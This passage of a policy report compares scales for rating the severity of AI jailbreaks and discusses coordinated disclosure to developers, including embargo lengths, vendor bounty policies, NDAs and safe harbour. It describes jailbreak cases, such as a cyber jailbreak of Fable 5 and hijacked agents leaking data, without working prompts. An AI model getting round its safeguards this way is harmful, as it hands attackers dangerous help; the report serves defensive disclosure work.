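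The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seems to have addressed this problem in version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but does not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

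The Forum's framework also has four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity score, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up the likelihood score. Assessors add the two scores to get a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings.

A floor and a ceiling are needed because a plain sum can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. The slightly useful public prompt might rate 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else, for a total of 10 out of 12. A jailbreak that completely removes a model's safeguards, but only one well-funded team can find and operate, might rate 3 on both severity measures and 0 on both likelihood measures, for a total of 6. Few people would want a security team to deal with the public prompt first. A ceiling based on capability gain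 would hold down the public prompt's rating, and a floor would keep the other jailbreak from looking minor. Under CJS, assessors can make only the second correction.

Here is what the lowest and highest ratings mean in the Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware describes them.

| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
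| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

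The capability gain scale defines a 0 by comparison with other tools, but a 3 by comparison with a model whose safeguards are off. A complete jailbreak of a fairly weak model therefore fits the description of a 3, even if that model without its safeguards is only a little better than the tools attackers already have. If assessors rate it 3, the rating isn't comparable to a 3 on a much stronger model. Anthropic's top rating is easier to compare between models because it depends on what an expert could do with the output.

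### The moving baseline

Anthropic and the Forum both measure capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month and no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is 0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the finding is CJS-0.

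The 2021 version also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would rate 0 for breadth, even though the vulnerability affected a huge amount of software. Such a finding matches Anthropic's example of output that justifies a higher level, which is a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

The same baseline helps determine what Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic wants its classifiers, the separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. It considers finding easier ones low-risk and useful to defenders. The classifiers still block many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Someone who gets past this margin has technically found a jailbreak, but may have unblocked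 only something Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

There is a good case for the moving baseline. If a jailbroken model explains an attack that appears in every beginner's tutorial, the attacker has gained nothing, and a security team that treats the answer as an emergency will have less time for real ones. Mitchell reports that Anthropic puts a textbook database attack at CJS-0 for this reason. The Forum's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware, is a model that agrees to knock a website offline, a service attackers can already buy on the black market. A 0 means that ordinary usage policies and security ratings are enough to handle the jailbreak, not that it is harmless or that the developer should ignore it.

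The Fable 5 case shows how much a severity score can depend on the baseline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstrations that had led to the export controls. If those tests were accurate and fully covered what the jailbreak could do, the finding would have scored CJS-0.

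But somebody has to decide what counts as already available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline for AI risk thresholds an open question that might benefit from common industry practice. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) added that a capability that is advanced today may later be commonplace defensive practice. A capability gain rating is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

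The list is especially important if it includes other companies' models, because each developer's ratings then depend partly on how careful its competitors are. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less by jailbreaking other companies' models, so those jailbreaks are rated less severe. The lower ratings accurately measure what each jailbreak adds, but they also mean that developers benefit from a competitor's carelessness.

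Jailbreaks that work across vendors, such as CERT/CC's two techniques from 2025, create a circular version of the same problem. If each company counted the other companies' jailbroken services as existing tools, they could all say the technique gave attackers nothing new. The obvious solution is to exclude from the baseline anything attackers can do only with the technique being assessed. An assessor would then compare the jailbroken model with the other models as they behave normally.

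A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If every year a new model were jailbroken and was slightly more useful to attackers than anything available the year before, each jailbreak would get a low rating because each step was small. After five years attackers could do far more than they could at the start, but nobody would have recorded a serious jailbreak. Developers who want to notice this need a second measurement against a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2026.

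The rule that scoring stops at zero also makes the result depend on how the finder demonstrates the jailbreak. A cautious researcher might have the model find an old, harmless vulnerability, since proving that the safeguards failed doesn't require creating a new weapon. The demonstrated capability gain is then 0, and scoring stops before breadth is considered, even if the same technique would also work on much more dangerous requests. The developer should test the technique on harder tasks before applying the rule, so that a researcher's caution doesn't lower the score.

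### Counting models and subjects

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, or JEF, depends less on judgement. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses it to sort the hundreds of submissions it receives each month, according to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community*. The score runs from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

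BV is the share of tested vendors whose models are vulnerable, and BM is the share of tested models that are vulnerable. RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works. FD, for fidelity, is the average score, from 0 to 1, for how detailed and correct the output is.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* works through a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models. It works on 2 of 3 subjects, with an average fidelity of 80 percent. The vendors contribute 1.5 points, the models 1.05, the subjects 2 and the fidelity 2.4:

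1.5 + 1.05 + 2 + 2.4 = 6.95

0DIN has five standard tests for a model's output. Four check for information about making illegal drugs, a nerve agent or weaponised anthrax, and the fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book the model reproduces word for word. A response must score at least 70 percent to qualify for a bounty, or 80 percent on the Harry Potter test. Because the scoring rules are fixed, two people who test the same responses should get the same result, whereas they could get different results with the D-Score or CJS.

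The score still depends on which models the tester includes. If the tester in the worked example had tried 31 models, the number at which 0DIN caps the count, and only the same seven were vulnerable, BM would fall from 0.7 to about 0.23 and the score from 6.95 to 6.24. 0DIN also rejects techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it has found those models too willing to break content rules. This rule acts partly as a baseline, though it concerns how easy the models are to jailbreak rather than what attackers gain.

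JEF is a better measure of how widely a jailbreak works than of how much harm it could do. All subjects count equally towards retargetability, so a technique that works for the nerve agent and anthrax gets the same rating as one that works for methamphetamine and Harry Potter. Vendors and models together account for four of the ten points. A jailbreak that unlocks every subject with perfect output, but works on only one of 31 models, scores about 6.55, less than the worked example. That ranking is wrong if the one model is far more capable than the others.

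"Breadth" has a different meaning on almost every scale. 0DIN uses it to cover vendors, models and subjects. Anthropic uses it to mean offensive tasks, so a jailbreak of a single model can get full marks. The Forum gives its top rating to a technique that works in two unrelated categories of cyberattack, so one that works in ten scores no higher. The D-Score's target scope is the range of deployed systems, regardless of what attackers can make them do.

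In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed four axes to the US government for scoring the severity of a jailbreak. One is "universality", the range of requests on which the jailbreak works, from a single prompt to several domains. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, with a low rating for capabilities that are already available. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The axes have no numbers or formula.

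The remaining axis, "depth", has no equivalent on the other scales. It separates jailbreaks that work for one question and answer from those that last through a whole conversation, or through a long task that the model carries out mostly by itself. Depth matters for cyberattacks because they usually take many steps, so a safeguard that recovers after one answer may still stop the attack. But a depth rating can go out of date quickly. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a single-turn jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

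### The scales compared

| | CJS (Anthropic) | Forum framework | JEF (0DIN) | CNAS axes | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | A cyber jailbreak | A cyber jailbreak | A jailbreak tactic | A jailbreak | A text about a finding |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | 0 to 10 | A judgement on four axes | 0 to 12 |
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain; 0 ends the scoring | Capability gain; floor and ceiling | Not rated | Part of unlocks | Not rated |
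| Breadth | Offensive tasks | Categories of attack | Vendors, models and subjects | Prompts and domains | Deployed systems |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Not rated | Part of diffusion | Reproducibility |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Not rated | Diffusion | Not rated |
| Defences | A reason to raise the level if none is near | Not rated | Not rated | Considered in the response | Defence availability |
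| Sets a disclosure tier | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the D-Score comes with guidance on what researchers should publish. Anthropic wants to use CJS for triage and for talking to governments. According to Kumari, the Forum's ratings are meant to help organisations decide what to fix first. 0DIN uses its test thresholds to decide which submissions are eligible for payment. CNAS wants the government's response to depend on severity, but the responses it lists for models are measures such as patching the jailbreak, checking users' identities or cutting off public access. It leaves publication to a standing process in which the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would authorise disclosure case by case.

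This division of labour is reasonable because a severity rating applies to the technique, and the same technique can appear in a one-sentence warning or in a paper with working prompts. Both texts would get the same rating, so it can't be the basis for choosing between them. Researchers could still use capability gain alongside the D-Score, because the D-Score doesn't rate harm.

### How publication changes the score

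Three of the severity scales include a rating for how easily attackers can get hold of a technique, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity on those scales. For example, a jailbreak that only a well-funded team could have found might score 8 on the Forum's framework, with 3 for gain, 3 for scope, 2 for deployment and 0 for discovery. If somebody posts the working prompt, the discovery rating rises to 3 and the total to 11, even though the model and the technique are the same. The jailbreak's JEF score would not change, because JEF has no such rating.

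A researcher who looks only at the current score could therefore wrongly decide to publish a secret jailbreak. Its secrecy lowers the score, which makes publication look safe, but publication would end the secrecy and raise the score. The researcher should work out the score twice, once for the current situation and once for the situation after publication. The two scores are three points apart for the secret jailbreak, but the same for the prompt that has been circulating for a month.

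The size of that difference can also mislead, because three extra points for discovery matter more when the jailbreak helps attackers more. Anthropic's exponential levels account for this. If each level is four times as serious as the one below it, and CJS-1 counts as one unit of harm, a publication that moves a jailbreak from CJS-1 to CJS-2 adds 3 units, while one that moves a jailbreak from CJS-3 to CJS-4 adds 48.

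Under Anthropic's definition of discoverability, a technique rates 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find, but it can also rate 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality doesn't stop other people from finding the jailbreak themselves, and if one researcher found it in an afternoon, someone else could too. A technique that is nearly as easy to find as a public one is supposed to get the highest rating, so an easily found jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential qualifies for both the highest and the lowest rating.

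Such discoveries may be common. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. The Forum's version avoids the problem by rating the resources an attacker would need to find the jailbreak, which don't depend on whether the first finder keeps it secret.

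If a jailbreak is rated lower because the researcher reported it privately and told nobody else, the developer may also fix it later. Posting it online would raise the rating and probably get a faster response. Anthropic's assessors can use their judgement to raise the level, but it would be simpler not to lower it for confidentiality.

### Defences and severity

Defence availability makes up a quarter of the D-Score. In CJS, the lack of a likely mitigation in the near future is only one possible reason to raise the level. If a developer has designed a good defence but hasn't installed it, the CJS level stays the same, which is sensible because attackers can still use the jailbreak. But the defence may greatly affect when a researcher should publish, and the researcher can't tell from a CJS level when an embargo should end.

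A developer's defence can lower a jailbreak's severity score indirectly by making the jailbreak harder to use. Anthropic gives a low rating for ease of weaponization when a jailbreak needs skilled prompting and many retries. After the Fable 5 report, according to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. If exactly 1 percent of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. The jailbreak still works, but it takes more effort and gives the developer many more chances to notice.

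Assessors have to judge whether a mitigation exists for the particular jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible adversarial prompt. If assessors treated that general weakness as a lack of mitigation, they would have a reason to raise the level of every jailbreak above CJS-0, and the exception would no longer separate serious cases from ordinary ones.

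### What the scales leave out

Resilient Cyber mainly criticises Anthropic's four axes for ignoring where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that can change a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Developers can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to do this part of the assessment themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores for local conditions either.

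The history of CVSS shows the risk of relying on severity alone. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that organisations that judged risk by CVSS severity alone did no better than if they had picked vulnerabilities at random. The US federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced CVSS-based patching deadlines with the decision trees of SSVC. Security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams that use the system's third version can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that CVSS-based methods require.

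None of the jailbreak scales rates evidence that attackers are using the technique. Discoverability is a weak substitute, because a criminal group can use a secret prompt every day, and a prompt can also be public for months without attracting anyone dangerous. A rating for actual use would be hard for outsiders to verify, since usually only the developer of a hosted model has the logs that would show it. It would still probably improve triage more than finer distinctions on the existing axes.

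CJS covers only cyberattacks, which is a more serious gap for anyone deciding what to disclose. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, and jailbreaks that help with weapons or illegal drugs are outside the scope of CJS. CERT/CC's two techniques worked on all of these subjects, but an assessor using CJS would rate them only for their value in hacking. If that value was zero, the official level would be "informational" even if the techniques got a model to help with dangerous chemistry.

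Starting with cyberattacks is understandable, because assessors can compare a jailbroken model with existing scanners and exploit tools on the same task. They have no comparison as convenient or safe for biological weapons. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System that also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of that project, considers it the natural place for a shared jailbreak scale. Until there is a shared scale, researchers who find a universal jailbreak should treat a cyber rating as a minimum and separately assess the worst misuse the technique allows.

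## Coordinated disclosure with developers

A severity score is useful only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it. Coordinated disclosure should give the developer time to respond and the finder a date after which they can publish. But many AI companies have nowhere to report jailbreaks, and those that pay for them usually make the finder promise to stay silent, even after a fix.

### From report to publication

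Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on chat models from two companies, A and B. CERT/CC usually recommends trying the vendor before asking a coordinator for help, so the researcher looks for each company's reporting channel, which may be a web form, a page on a bug bounty platform or an email address. Many of the AI researchers who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which channel to use for which flaw. They were even less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

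The report has to let the company's staff reproduce the problem, and the model's name isn't enough. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude in several versions and modes, through its own website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the version, the access route and the location, since laws differ by location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. A jailbreak report should also give a success rate, such as 14 of 20 fresh conversations, because staff can check it and a single screenshot may show a fluke.

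A researcher can send the developer a private report before the evidence is complete. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes that a private report require only credible observations and a human reviewer's approval, with stricter checks before a public advisory. This seems right, because a mistaken private report wastes a few hours of staff time, while a mistaken advisory can alarm everyone who uses the product.

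Company A's staff then try to confirm the problem, decide whether their programme covers it and rate it. If nobody at Company A answers, the researcher can publish alone or bring in a coordinator. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two has been published without their involvement. Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions to get a company's attention is risky, so a coordinator is the better choice in that case.

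CERT/CC typically replies to a report within 24 to 48 hours. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports for lack of time. Other common reasons for declining a report are weak evidence and narrowly distributed software. Staff give priority to reports with high CVSS scores, which may put jailbreaks at a disadvantage. CVSS measures damage to the vulnerable system, while a jailbreak mostly harms people outside it.

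Towards the end of a case, before publication, CERT/CC shares a draft advisory with the vendor, the finder and downstream vendors (companies that build the affected product into their own). By then, it may also have told outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure about the vulnerability, if it trusts them and they can help. When a vendor disputes the assessment, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement with the advisory. CERT/CC makes the final decision about what appears on its own website, but it tells finders that they own the information and may publish it themselves at any time.

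If CERT/CC declines the case and the vendor can't be reached, CERT/CC suggests that the finder consider publishing independently. Ideally, the published text would give users enough information to understand the problem and protect themselves, but would not include a full working exploit. This counts as partial publication in the tiered frameworks.

### How long an embargo lasts

CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contains that rule. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

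Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, gives vendors 90 days to fix a bug before making it public. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team allows 30 days after the fix for users to install the patch, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). A bug fixed on day 80 may therefore stay private until day 110. The 90-day deadline still applies. Google Project Zero lists reports it made to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

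The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, sets a longer disclosure period of 120 days but allows no extensions. It cuts the period to 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability.

| Organisation | Standard embargo | Exceptions | Effect of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter for active exploitation or especially serious threats; longer for changes to standards or core operating system components | None on the standard deadline |
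| Project Zero | 90 days | Vendors can request a grace period | Up to 30 days for users to install it before details appear |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days for active exploitation; the timeline may lapse if the vendor won't fix the problem | VulnCheck treats the patch as public disclosure |

Only Project Zero's additional 30 days depend on a patch. The main deadlines expire whether or not a patch exists, so they can also end an embargo on a jailbreak that the developer can only partly mitigate. Some researchers would rather delay publication until a defence is available.

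The 30 days are harder to justify for a hosted chat model, whose users have nothing to install. Willis (2025), who announced Project Zero's current policy, points out that a software vulnerability isn't fixed for users until they install the update. He was concerned about the delay before a supplier's patch reaches the products that contain its code. A similar delay can occur with AI when an application company keeps using an older version of a model, or runs its own copy and has to add new safeguards itself. In those cases 30 days may be reasonable.

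Under CERT/CC's exception for serious threats, the seriousness of a software vulnerability is a reason to publish it earlier, so that defenders can protect themselves. The people at risk from a jailbreak can rarely protect themselves, so the case for keeping the prompt private is stronger when the jailbreak is more serious. Governments and other developers may still need to hear about it sooner.

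When several vendors are vulnerable, the finder also has to decide when the disclosure period starts. In CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case, 45 days from the first notices ended on 20 April, five days before publication. X was notified about a month after the first companies, so CERT/CC would have had to wait until 23 May to give it a full 45 days. Giving every company a full 90 days would have delayed publication until 7 July and extended the first companies' embargo to 123 days.

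A common publication date is safer than separate ones, because almost the same wording worked on all the services and attackers could use an advisory about one company's fix against the others. The finder can make a common date fair by contacting every vendor on the same day. In the example, the researcher should write to Company B while waiting for Company A, without assuming that A will pass the report on.

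Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report's date and deadline, but no technical details. Schneier on Security expressed mixed feelings about the change. The idea looks attractive for jailbreaks, because few attackers would be surprised to learn that somebody had found one in a particular model, and the public could see how long the developer had known. The notice would have to leave out the type of request that worked, since that might give attackers a useful hint.

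OpenAI and Anthropic now report vulnerabilities as well as receive reports of them, because their models discover flaws in other companies' software. Syed and Khan cite OpenAI's September 2025 policy and Anthropic's March 2026 policy for handling these discoveries, both of which provide for human review and coordinated disclosure. The two companies therefore rely on other vendors to have a working channel for outside reports.

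### The policies of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh measured how common such channels are in the AI industry in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They drew their sample of 264 distinct companies from the market analysis firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI-related categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in standard security contact files, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches, then checked the company's own site.

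The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36 percent of its sample. About a quarter of these published some information about their security, but that is little use to someone with a vulnerability to report. Of the full sample, 40 percent paid for valid reports and 16 percent accepted them under a written policy without paying. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact.

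Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues split these companies' policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.816). The researchers also used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

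Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, of which three accepted them and eight excluded them. The often-quoted acceptance rate of 27 percent is therefore based on very few companies. It also makes vendors look more receptive than they are, since only three of the 264, about 1 percent, explicitly invited reports of jailbreaks. By contrast, every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data or actions without permission accepted reports of them, as did nine out of ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors take extraction seriously because it threatens their own intellectual property.

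The study divides the vendors into these groups.

| Approach | Vendors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages AI reports, with guidance on what to submit | 9 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| Adds AI to an existing policy | 29 | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
| Offers an unpaid alternative channel for AI issues | 8 | OpenAI, Cohere, GitHub |
| Accepts reports but doesn't mention AI | 115 | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
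| Explicitly refuses AI reports | 7 | Tripadvisor, Nubank |
| Has no channel | 96 | Otter |

A developer whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still act on reports of AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy but fixed a vulnerability in which hostile text could make its agent run arbitrary code. Google and Meta are in the most welcoming group, but both exclude jailbreaks.

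Companies that excluded AI problems gave several reasons. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably. Only two said they couldn't patch it, although the lack of a patch is a major difficulty for the theory of coordinated disclosure.

According to Piao and colleagues' summary, the version at the 2026 USENIX Security conference covers the same 264 vendors and gives the same figure of 36 percent without a policy. But the record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and some of the largest developers have since changed what they accept.

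### What the largest developers accept

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. One example is third-party text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information. To qualify, the hijack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but researchers can apply to join the private bounties that OpenAI periodically runs for particular harms, such as biological risks. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which many harmful jailbreaks would lack.

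An AI Frontiers article by Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave describes the other companies' terms as of August 2026. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. Their account is well informed, but it is not neutral because they are campaigning for better reporting channels.

| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
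| OpenAI | Private bounties for particular harms | Application, acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | A bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | A programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Feedback tools inside the product | No promise of a reply |
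| Meta | None through its disclosure programme | Jailbreaks are out of scope |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A safety email address | Outside the bounty |

Anthropic's cyber programme is the closest of these to ordinary coordinated disclosure. A researcher can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and is explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The programme's main weakness is its narrow scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. They may be right, though Anthropic could also reasonably think that prompts for biological weapons need tighter control.

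Piao and colleagues quote Google as excluding jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and complete mitigation may be infeasible. AI Frontiers also reports Google's argument that solutions require long-term work across several disciplines. The "own session" argument makes sense if the programme exists to protect users from each other, since no other account is affected. But a jailbreak can still harm people outside the session, such as someone who receives a phishing email that the jailbroken model wrote.

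The argument about infeasibility is stronger, but it doesn't fully support Google's position. Developers can't prevent every jailbreak, but they can often block one that has been reported, as Anthropic did with the technique that had triggered the Fable 5 suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that some defences need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A company that feared thousands of trivial reports could exclude them. OpenAI already gives rude language and information that any search engine would find as examples of what it won't accept.

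Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* encourages users to send detailed reports through its Bug Hunters programme first, and says researchers can also report vulnerabilities through feedback buttons. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label a response as unsafe but could not describe the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. These labels may help Google collect examples of bad answers, but they don't explain how a universal jailbreak works, and that one method could produce thousands of bad answers.

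In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is working on the problem, and so has no basis for deciding how long to wait.

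### Non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the researcher promises to keep information secret. An embargo also requires secrecy, but only until a date that both sides know. Under the agreements for jailbreak bounties, secrecy ends only if the company consents. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's programme bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside it, "even resolved ones", without express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

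Suppose Company A accepts the researcher's jailbreak under terms like Anthropic's and blocks it within two weeks. The researcher asks to publish a one-sentence description of the weakness. Company A refuses, perhaps because the description would be embarrassing, and it doesn't have to give a reason. The prompt, the method and the general description all stay private with no release date, so the researcher, who chose coordinated disclosure, ends up withholding the finding.

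Under the D-Score, only findings in the top band are kept completely secret. An indefinite NDA applies the same restriction to any finding the company accepts, even one whose score would allow some publication.

The agreement can also prevent the researcher from warning Company B. If it requires the findings to be kept secret, telling B that the same prompt works on its model may be a breach. AI Frontiers calls the position legally ambiguous, which is enough to deter an individual without a lawyer. Meanwhile, B's model remains vulnerable to a technique that A's engineers already understand. The researcher can reduce this risk by reporting to both companies before signing anything, but they may lose the bounty by doing so.

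Company A could itself warn B. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it more and to publish how much they use it. The agreement is a useful backup, but a researcher bound by an NDA still depends on A choosing to help a competitor, and B may not be a member.

A prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon shouldn't appear online the day after the developer installs a filter, since the filter may fail or the prompt may still work elsewhere. Companies also need to know that people they pay for testing won't publish the dangerous answers they obtained. These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers private, but much weaker reasons to hide that a universal jailbreak existed, how long the company took to respond, or whether it ever did.

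Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement that follows this distinction. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential permanently, but let researchers publish a high-level account after a fix, or after a reasonable period if there is no fix. Researchers could also inform governments and other vulnerable developers. A company could adopt these terms without giving up control of anything an attacker could use directly, so it is hard to see a safety argument against them.

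Some security professionals refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). VulnCheck won't take part in programmes that prohibit public disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. CERT/CC advises finders to check, before reporting anything, whether they or their employers are already subject to an NDA. AI Frontiers cites hostile comments on the Hacker News forum about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty as an early sign that skilled testers are staying away. A few forum comments are weak evidence, however, and nobody has counted the people who declined to apply.

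### Safe harbour and shared reports

Finders also need protection from the developers they report to. Testing a jailbreak usually means asking a model for harmful content, which the developer's usage policy forbids. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish good-faith research. A legal safe harbour protects finders from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension.

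Longpre and researchers from more than a dozen institutions called for both in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they wanted to combine these protections with rules requiring finders to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. Without such an arrangement, a careful researcher who gives the developer their name runs a greater legal risk than someone who posts the jailbreak anonymously.

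Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of the others. The higher figure probably overstates the protection for people who test jailbreaks because, as AI Frontiers notes, a safe harbour may not clearly cover work that the same policy excludes from its scope. A researcher could be protected when looking for leaked customer data but not when testing whether the model refuses questions about nerve agents.

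The 2025 proposal also included a standard flaw report. Stanford HAI describes it as a card with the usual elements of a software vulnerability report, meant to help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. The proposal called for a shared centre to coordinate disclosure across the industry, because a flaw in one model often appears in others with similar training data or designs.

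FLARE-AI puts the reporting part of this plan into practice. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Finders wanted a short form, while the staff who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form begins with a few classification questions and then shows only the fields that apply. It has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required.

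The finder can download the finished report and send it privately, in which case FLARE-AI neither stores nor forwards it. The finder can also choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and public incident databases. In the jailbreak example, Companies A and B could receive the same information on the same day if both accept reports this way.

The form also allows anonymous reports, which only 3 of the 12 systems in the team's survey did. Anonymity gives some protection to researchers who have no safe harbour, though it makes payment and follow-up questions harder. FLARE-AI also has guidance for cases involving child sexual abuse material, where a well-meaning finder could break the law by attaching the evidence. Only the AI Incident Database had such guidance among the surveyed systems.

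The FLARE-AI form makes it easy to send one report to two companies, but it doesn't oblige either of them to act on it. Sending the report may also breach an NDA that the finder has already signed with one of them. The tool is most useful alongside programmes that explicitly permit finders to notify other vendors, such as Anthropic's for cyber jailbreaks.

The finder may also not know who the other vendors are. Many AI applications run on another company's model, and it isn't always clear which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that application companies forward relevant reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they use. Forwarding is more reliable, since the application company knows which version it runs, but disclosure takes less effort and also helps with future reports.

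### A 90-day embargo in 2026

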